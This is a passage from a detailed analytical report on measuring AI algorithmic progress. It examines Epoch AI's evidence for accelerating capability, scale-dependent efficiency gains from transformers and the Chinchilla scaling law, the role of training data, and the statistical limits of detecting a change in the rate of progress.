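2. Fit each curve to those models.
3. Use each curve to predict the results of later models, and measure the typical error over the next six months.
4. Add the next model to the data and repeat.

Epoch AI chose a six-month period for its main test in advance and also checked shorter and longer periods. The main conclusions held when it prepared the data in four different ways. One of these spread the improvement between two record-setting models evenly over the days between them, because otherwise companies could appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

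On three of the four measures, capability has grown faster than a single line from 2023 onwards would predict. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is about two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

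The separate lines have an advantage over the other curves because they use information about whether each new model is a reasoning model. Nobody could have known in early 2024 that this distinction would matter. The success of the separate lines is good evidence that reasoning models follow a different trend, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like this. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

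If WeirdML's trend is steady, the acceleration might be limited to skills that companies have deliberately trained models in. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to verify.

A more basic objection is that the measures may be misleading. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to an IQ scale, on which a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing at the bottom as at the top. The choice of benchmarks also depends on what current models can do. The essay suggests that the ECI and METR's time horizon may both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of a real acceleration. The WeirdML result partly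 answers this objection. Epoch AI calculated that index in much the same way as its mathematics index and found no acceleration, so the statistical method does not automatically produce one, although the choice of benchmarks still could.

### Whether reasoning models are the cause

The timing of reasoning models does not perfectly match the acceleration. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after the ECI breakpoint. The whole 90% interval for the breakpoint, from March 2023 to August 2024, comes before that release. The timing fits better for METR's time horizon, where Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

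The early breakpoint may be a side effect of making the two fitted lines meet. If capability jumps in September, the steeper line has to begin some months earlier to reach the new level in time. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines show the size of this effect. On these lines, reasoning models start 4.7 points above non-reasoning models in September 2024 and gain 14 points a year, compared with 6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

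But the same data suggest that non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their highest score rose by only 0.3 points between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It rose by 11 points over the following year, up to the release of GPT-4.5. The trend of 6 points a year is an average over both periods.

This pattern has several possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been unusually capable for its release date, which would make progress over the next year look slow. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval more than nine points wide. GPT-4.5 had one of the largest publicly known pre-training runs, so part of the later gain came from compute. Some non-reasoning models may also have benefited from training on reasoning models' chains of thought, but some of the acceleration may have been unrelated to reasoning models.

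The effect of reasoning is also difficult to separate from everything else that changed. Within a few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, train models to write long chains of thought, and spend more inference compute on each answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean. Its later analysis counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it largely compares earlier models with later ones. Any other improvement since then, such as better data, would also make the trend for reasoning models steeper.

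### From faster capability to faster algorithms

Suppose the acceleration in capability is real. It still does not follow that algorithmic progress has sped up by the same proportion. The simplest way to connect the two is to assume that capability rises by a fixed amount whenever effective compute increases tenfold:

points gained per year = k × log₁₀(C × A)

C is the factor by which training compute grows each year, A is the factor by which efficiency grows, and k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

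If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold before the acceleration, which is close to the published trends, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year in that period, k is about 7.1.

Now make the capability trend 1.9 times as steep, and leave k and the growth of training compute unchanged. The logarithm of effective compute must grow 1.9 times as fast, so its yearly factor becomes 15^1.9, or about 172. Training compute still supplies only a factor of 5. Efficiency has to supply the rest:

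172 / 5 ≈ 34

On these assumptions, algorithmic progress rose from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 34, and the halving time fell from seven and a half months to less than two and a half. A 90% acceleration in capability implies a far larger one in efficiency because it raises the annual growth factor of effective compute to the power of 1.9, nearly squaring it. Growth in compute itself stays fixed, so the whole increase must come from efficiency.

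It is hard to believe that a rate of 34 times a year could last long. After two years at that rate, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly GPT-4's training compute, with less than 2 × 10²² FLOP. Direct estimates of recent models' efficiency provide a separate check on the 34-fold rate.

The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the capability trend. At the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, where capability sped up by a factor of 1.3, efficiency would grow about 7-fold a year. At the upper end, where the factor is 3.1, it would grow almost 900-fold. The 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon gives about 9-fold a year, if the logarithm of the time horizon responds to effective compute in the same way. This calculation therefore cannot provide a reliable rate, although even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the old rate.

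The assumed fivefold growth in compute is also uncertain and may be too high for some companies. Lower growth would strengthen the case for faster algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, an increase of only 1.6 times a year over almost two and a half years. Using that rate in the second half of the calculation would raise the implied efficiency gain above 100. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, implies growth of close to four times a year from GPT-4.

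Omitting compute has the opposite effect, making the efficiency gain look larger than it is. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI has said that it used ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1, released four months earlier. But total training compute grows much less than tenfold while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. If this stage goes from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, the total rises by only 9%. If it goes from almost nothing to the same amount as pre-training within a year, the total doubles, and the implied efficiency gain falls from 34 times to 17 times. Outsiders do not know where particular models fall in this range. Redwood Research guesses that reinforcement learning for o3 took about as much compute as pre-training GPT-4, while Epoch AI puts it at a tenth of the compute for o3's own pre-training.

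Counting operations alone also misses part of the effect. When companies had barely begun to use reinforcement learning, each extra FLOP of it achieved much more than an extra FLOP of pre-training. The calculation counts this as greater efficiency, but the advantage should shrink as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

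The equation also leaves out inference compute, which reasoning models use to raise their scores. The implied efficiency gain falls to about sixfold if reinforcement learning doubles the growth of training compute, as before, and the growing use of inference compute is worth an extra threefold increase in training compute each year.

The remaining assumption is that k stayed the same. It may have risen, because reinforcement learning concentrates on mathematics and programming, which also feature heavily in capability measures. A tenfold increase in effective compute might therefore add more points now than it did in 2023. The table shows how the result changes with k, still assuming that capability is rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

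| Assumption after the acceleration | Implied efficiency growth per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5×, k unchanged | 34× | 2.4 months |
| Compute grows 10×, k unchanged | 17× | 2.9 months |
| Compute and inference together worth 30×, k unchanged | 5.7× | 4.8 months |
| Compute grows 5×, k rises by 25% | 12× | 3.3 months |
| Compute grows 5×, k rises by 50% | 6.2× | 4.6 months |
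| Compute grows 10×, k rises by 25% | 6.1× | 4.6 months |
| Compute grows 57×, k unchanged | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Compute grows 5×, k rises by 90% | 3× | 7.6 months |

The last two rows show what could explain the whole acceleration if algorithmic progress had not changed. Compute from all sources would have to grow 57-fold a year, or each tenfold increase in effective compute would have to add 90% more points than before. Neither is likely on its own over several years, but smaller changes to both could together have the same effect. If compute and inference together contributed a 30-fold increase a year and k rose by 25%, efficiency would need to grow only twofold a year, which is slower than the old rate.

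A larger k might also be a form of algorithmic progress. If reinforcement learning makes each additional FLOP more useful, the new scaling curve is steeper than the old one. The gain then depends on the amount of compute, so neither 3 nor 34 would describe it at every scale.

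## The case that no single rate exists

The cases for steady and for accelerating algorithmic progress both assume that it has a rate, which some researchers doubt. They argue that the measured rate depends on how much compute the models use, which older method serves as the baseline, and which data and tests are used. Two analysts could then study the same models, make no mistakes and still report different trends.

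### Small gains from most inventions

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who looked for the inventions behind the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablation experiments, which replace one component of a modern model with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured its performance by its error in predicting web text.

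Most components made little difference. Among the changes to the transformer itself, the largest efficiency gain was 87%, from normalising the network's internal values before its main operation instead of after it. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function improved it by 17%. Newer learning-rate schedules improved it by less than 5%.

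The gains from individual improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components close to those of the 2017 original. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Components from the same period work better together, so swapping them one at a time exaggerates each one's contribution.

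They then compared the modern transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer. An LSTM carries forward a running memory of what it has read. At the small scale of these experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying this by other studies' estimates for three more improvements (2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens) gives a total gain of about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold estimate.

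### Inventions that are worth more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. They fitted a curve of this form to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L and C are again error and training compute, and 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α, which sets how steeply the curve falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and only 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' curves are therefore nearly parallel, so the newer components provide about the same benefit at any scale.

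This difference means that the transformer's advantage keeps growing. To find out how fast, set the errors of an LSTM and a retro transformer equal:

1. The fitted values of A are 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the retro transformer, so 39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C_T^(−0.089).
2. Solving for the LSTM's compute shows that it grows in proportion to C_T^(0.089/0.067), or C_T^1.33.
3. The ratio C_LSTM/C_T therefore grows in proportion to C_T^0.33.

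Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage over the LSTM. On these curves, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a retro transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 30 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 implies a more even split, with a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. The older advice becomes less efficient as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste from the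 Chinchilla equation, without running new experiments. Their formula gives a waste factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

They extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. The table shows the gains since 2012. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
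|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions they did not test, or errors in their own exponents. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in ten years.

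These results conflict with the factor of 7.2 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer in 2024. Their equation applied the same percentage cut in error at every scale, so it could not have revealed an advantage that grows this quickly with scale. They did say 7.2 might be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute. In 2025, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this and assumed it did not.

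### How growing compute can look like invention

If a method's advantage grows with compute, a few discoveries can look like years of steady innovation. Suppose a company adopts the retro transformer, never improves it, and increases training compute fourfold every year. The table shows the approximate efficiency gain an analyst would measure, based on the fitted curves.

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the retro transformer |
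|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 60× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 160× | 1× |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 390× | 1× |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 960× | 1× |

Efficiency measured against the LSTM grows by 58% a year, although nobody has invented anything since year 0. The trend is a smooth exponential because compute grows exponentially. If the company began to increase compute tenfold a year, measured efficiency would grow 2.1-fold a year, and the analyst would report that algorithmic progress had accelerated.

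In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the 2024 study's halving time of eight months mostly reflects growing returns from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A commenter on the essay doubted this because the study's data include models from different years with similar amounts of compute. If the later models were no better, the commenter argued, the statistical fit should show no progress. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because compute and date rise together so closely in the data.

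Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates that between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did at the frontier, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These estimates use the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which had somewhat different totals. Almost all of the gain at constant compute came from replacing the LSTM, so progress would look much slower in a period without such a replacement.

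Progress would not necessarily have been this slow if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed compute budget, they might have worked harder on methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories do. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they test only methods that researchers actually invented.

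### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense transformer uses all its parameters every time. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a dense transformer.

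Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% figure describes how much compute an obsolete design would need to keep up, while a company planning its next model would usually want to know how much better its methods are than last year's. Efficiency measured against the LSTM can keep rising for years even if no one improves on current methods.

The zero in this example is less certain than the principle, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts always doubles efficiency, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies and did not test. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. If either is right, efficiency would also rise when measured against a dense transformer, though not necessarily at the same rate as against an LSTM.

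### An extrapolation from very small models

This argument is weak because the experiments were small. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and took around 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. The final experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the first version of the paper for Epoch AI and described its method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He also noted that scale dependence might itself vary with scale, so the gap between the two designs might not keep widening as it does among tiny models.

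Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Changing this difference by 25% in either direction, which moves an exponent by only about 0.006, gave totals from 485 to 35,860 when they held the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. When they let the curves move at that point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the results within the range they had measured. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

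The curves fit the experimental results closely, so the main uncertainty is whether each design was trained as well as it could be. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would reduce the transformer's advantage at large scale. They tried a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the single-layer version at every size.

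Other studies give mixed support. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs when modelling speech. But Yamini Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that several machine translation architectures, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer, differed little in how they responded to more data.

The total of 3,360 is therefore a rough guess, and its closeness to 22,000 is weak evidence that either number is right. The finding that transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows is better supported, because it comes from the experiments themselves. Even a modest difference in exponents makes the measured rate depend on scale and baseline. Ho similarly gave the results quite a lot of weight but did not consider them conclusive. He noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thought better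 data explained more easily.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency had risen tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two models do not look different enough to explain such a gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data.

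Millidge's main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training method, but Qwen3 performs far better. Its developers trained it on more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks, while Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, which he puts at around $1 billion each.

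Millidge bases this on experience in the field and calls it "theoretically just vibes". He also thinks that true algorithmic advances, mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning, had begun to matter more by 2025. To settle the question, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of compute.

Two researchers published a similar experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public dataset of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a set of pages selected for usefulness by a trained filter. The researchers trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

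At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, while newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. That is well below most published rates, though the experiment did not include post-training, synthetic data or material written by experts.

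The results also depended on the test. Models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, an older and less varied collection. The Pile includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, which probably help little with easy multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test could have reversed that ranking, and would have given a different rate of progress for the same years.

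The gains from selecting better training data may shrink as models grow, unlike the gains from the transformer. Careful selection helps a small model a great deal because its capacity is limited. A large model can absorb more low-quality text, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, and that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. The 12-fold gain might therefore be much smaller at the frontier. Some improvements to model recipes might be worth more there, because they keep very large training runs stable or allow longer texts.

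However, better data cannot explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data improves those predictions only slightly. Better data matters more for estimates based on benchmarks, which resemble the tasks that companies now write training data for.

### Whether the published rates measure the same thing

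Byrnes argues that several well-known estimates agree only by coincidence. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of eight months for language models, Amodei guessed six, and a separate 2025 study of prices by Gundlach and colleagues implies about seven and a half. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model, whereas the study of prices measured the cost of using one. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in that cost to distilling ever better large models into small ones.

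Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He treats other advances separately. Some make long texts practical to process, and he does not know how to quantify them. Others make better use of the hardware, but these gains are limited because a chip cannot exceed its maximum speed.

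He also suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they have made a real 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who multiplies this improvement by the growth in the number of chips will overstate the total gain, because the company is using its chips no better than it did before the purchase.

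As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. The cost therefore halved every nine months, close to the usual figure for algorithmic progress. But Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of hardware 2.5 and better data 8. He did not test this breakdown, but it shows how several causes can combine to produce the usual rate.

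Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, and some replies challenged his numbers. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a new optimiser that the commenter thought was worth a factor of two by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that the techniques were important but came after the period the paper covered. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning methods from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

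The same commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of models from 2023 to match them on a common-sense test, apparently without distillation or data aimed at the test. Byrnes thought better data was a likely explanation, since DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, the example shows that laboratories can differ tenfold in efficiency at the same time, and that later models are not always more efficient.

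Byrnes and some readers also disagreed about whether progress is faster now. Some readers pointed out that Amodei's fourfold figure was for the present, not for the whole period since 2018. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. One reader answered that far more researchers now work on the problem, and another thought that catching up with existing capabilities had become considerably faster.

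Reasoning models make it even harder to assign credit for progress. Byrnes counts reinforcement learning for reasoning among the changes that can't really be described as efficiency gains. A commenter disagreed, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. But the commenter also pointed out that the training problems would be useless without the learning method, so there is no clear way to divide the gain between data and algorithms. The gain may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes a model already achieves, and a very small model may achieve too few to learn from. Forethought expects the gain to grow with compute for this reason, but knows of no study that has measured how it changes with scale.

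## Whether the data could reveal a change of rate

If algorithmic progress had sped up or slowed down before 2024, the older studies would probably have missed it. The main equations for both images and language allow only one rate for the whole period, so a steady trend is partly an assumption. The researchers had too little data to estimate anything more detailed, and the tests they could run would have detected only enormous changes.

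### Why the studies assumed a constant rate

Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating the efficiency of image classifiers separately for each year, which would have shown fast and slow years. They decided against it because their 124 models came disproportionately from the later years, and the yearly estimates would have been too noisy. Each estimate would have relied on about a dozen models on average, and on fewer in the early years. They describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fitting one rate to all the years gives a fairly stable estimate, but it will be wrong about any period in which progress was unusually fast or slow.

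Yearly estimates are especially bad for detecting a change of rate, because their errors add up. If each year's efficiency estimate has a typical error of s, the gain from one year to the next is the difference between two estimates, so its typical error is √2 × s, or about 1.4s. Acceleration is the difference between two successive gains, so its typical error is √6 × s, or about 2.4s.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against concluding that the pace of innovation was constant. Even their single-rate equation was difficult to fit, because several very different sets of parameter values matched the data almost equally well. The best fit switched from one set to another in 2–5% of random resamples.

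In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency grew exponentially at a constant rate. They tried alternatives in which the scaling exponents changed over time, so that newer methods gained more from each increase in scale. Their preferred equation explained about 91% of the variation in the results of models left out of the fit, and the alternatives typically explained 88–91%. The data could barely distinguish between these accounts of progress, so the constant-rate equation's good fit is not evidence that the rate was constant.

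### How the threshold affects the rate

Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance avoids some of these statistical assumptions, but the result depends on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time for image classifiers at five levels of accuracy. The last column converts their figures into yearly gains.

| Share of images classified correctly | Halving time | Efficiency gain per year |
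|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The figure for 88% is absurd as a measure of how fast researchers were innovating. Their equation, which predicts accuracy by multiplying a compute term by a data term, helps explain it. With the fitted values, the data term for a 2012 model trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images is 0.86, so no amount of compute could get the model above 86% accuracy. It would need slightly less compute than AlexNet to reach 60%, and roughly 400 million times as much to reach 84%. As better methods raise this ceiling a little each year, the compute needed to reach an accuracy just below it falls very quickly.

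Researchers move to harder tests as models master the old ones, and this can create a false appearance of acceleration. An analyst who used the 60% level for the early years and the 84% level for the later ones would see the halving time fall from 7.7 months to 5.4, even if the underlying pace stayed constant.

Fitting one equation to all the models effectively averages over the possible thresholds. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, this takes a lot of data, and it relies on a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

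### Comparing the rate before and after a chosen year

Ho and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find a change of rate in the older data. They added a variable to their preferred equation that was 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later models. This let them estimate a separate halving time for each period. They repeated the test with each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff.

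The median estimate of the rate of progress was higher after the cutoff in all five tests. The difference was very large for 2017 but usually slight for the other years. Ho and colleagues concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also described the test as statistically underpowered, so it could easily miss a real change.

The five tests are not independent, so five results in the same direction are more likely to arise by chance than five heads in five coin tosses, which happens about 3% of the time. A model from 2015 counts as "before" in all five tests, and one from 2021 counts as "after". A few unusually inefficient early models could therefore tilt every result in the same direction.

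The result for 2017 is also hard to interpret. Data from before that year are sparse, so the estimate of the earlier rate is particularly uncertain. The transformer appeared in mid-2017, and a one-time gain soon after the cutoff could look like a faster rate. If the transformer had permanently sped up progress, the cutoff at the start of 2018 should also have shown a large difference.

Another check by Ho and colleagues shows how uncertain the estimates become when researchers divide the data. They estimated a halving time of 8.8 months for the non-transformers alone, which were slightly more than half the models, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A halving time of −30.6 months would mean that methods got worse, with the compute needed for a given performance doubling every 30.6 months. In the version they presented at NeurIPS, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months. With about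 half the data, they could not reliably tell whether methods had improved at all, and a before-and-after test has to estimate two rates from the same limited set of models.

### How big a change the test could have detected

A rough calculation shows that such a test is weak. The 95% interval for the full set of language models was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

1. Convert the halving times into doublings of efficiency per year, by dividing 12 by the number of months. The interval becomes 0.84 to 2.67, and the central estimate of 8.4 months becomes 1.43.
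2. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is (2.67 − 0.84)/3.92, or 0.47 doublings a year.
3. Split the models into two equal groups. Each has half the data, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.66.
4. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √2 times larger again, or 0.93.
5. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 1.8 doublings a year.

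The smallest detectable difference is therefore larger than the whole estimated rate of 1.43 doublings a year. Progress could have stopped completely halfway through the period, or doubled in speed from a halving time of 8.4 months to 4.2, and the test would probably have missed it. Even a true difference of 1.8 doublings a year would be significant only about half the time, because random error would push the estimate below the cutoff in the other half. For an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard when researchers plan a study, the difference would have to be about 2.6 doublings a year.

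This approximation is optimistic. It accounts for each group having fewer models but not for each covering a shorter period. If models are evenly spaced over time, halving the period from eight years to four doubles the standard error again. The real models are not evenly spaced, and several often come from the same paper, which makes them less informative than the same number of unrelated models. The calculation also treats the uncertainty as symmetrical.

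The original interval may also be too narrow. Epoch AI later recalculated it with updated data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, with the central estimate still at about threefold. The table shows how fast progress would have to be after the midpoint for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Assumption | Smallest detectable difference (doublings a year) | Rate needed after the midpoint |
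|---|---|---|
| Original interval, half the models in each group | 1.8 | 9.6× a year |
| Original interval, half the models and half the period | 3.7 | 34× a year |
| Recalculated interval, half the models in each group | 5.4 | 128× a year |

By coincidence, the recent acceleration in capability would also imply a rate of 34-fold a year, which is implausibly high, if nothing else changed. The older data might not have revealed even an acceleration of that size. The wide interval also limits comparisons with newer models, because the old rate could have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, and a new estimate within that range cannot by itself show that progress has sped up.

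### Compute and algorithms improved together

Collecting data on more models would reduce the random error, but the effects of compute and algorithms would still be hard to separate because both improved at the same time. If compute had grown by exactly the same factor every year, nobody could separate the two effects statistically, because each year would bring the same increase in compute and the same improvement in methods. The data can help separate them only because some models used much more or less compute than was typical for their date.

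An error in dividing the credit for gains between compute and algorithms can also look like an acceleration. Suppose each doubling of effective compute raises a score by one point, and algorithms always contribute 1.5 doublings a year. Training compute doubles twice a year at first and later three times a year, so the score rises by 3.5 points a year and then by 4.5. An analyst who wrongly believes that a doubling is worth only half a point will conclude that effective compute doubled seven times a year and then nine. After subtracting the growth in training compute, the analyst will report that algorithmic progress rose from five doublings a year to six, when it actually stayed at 1.5.

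Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the 2024 language study may also be biased because it assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, while the quality of a laboratory's methods may affect how much compute and data it chooses to use.

The bias could go in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. The equation would then attribute to data some of the gains that came from better methods, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. But a company with better methods may also beat its competitors with less data. Models trained on less data would then look surprisingly good, and the equation would overestimate progress.

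Whitfill tested this with simulated results, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language study. The true rate of progress was 45% a year in every simulation. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's dataset size and the quality of its methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

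A constant bias of this kind would distort the rates before and after a break in much the same way, so it need not create a false acceleration. A bias that changes over time is a greater problem. If the largest spenders had the best methods in one period and smaller companies caught up in the next, the measured rate could rise even if the true rate stayed the same.

### How much lower the true rate could be

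Whitfill also gives a reason to think the published rate is much too high. In experiments that kept the methods fixed, the exponent for training data was about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from their collection of models. The rate of progress in the use of data is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so using 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated rate about nine times lower. Effective data would double about every seven years instead of every nine months.

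Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But in the later review for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold correction may be too large. The preferred equation in the language study leaves out E, the error that would remain even with unlimited resources. Leaving out E makes the total error seem to fall more slowly as data increases, and should have the same effect over time. Both the exponent and the yearly improvement would then be too small by about the same proportion, so their ratio would change little. Consistent with this, the estimated halving time barely changed when Ho and colleagues restored E. The missing term does not rule out the selection bias, but it could explain part of the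 gap between the exponents without any error in the rate.

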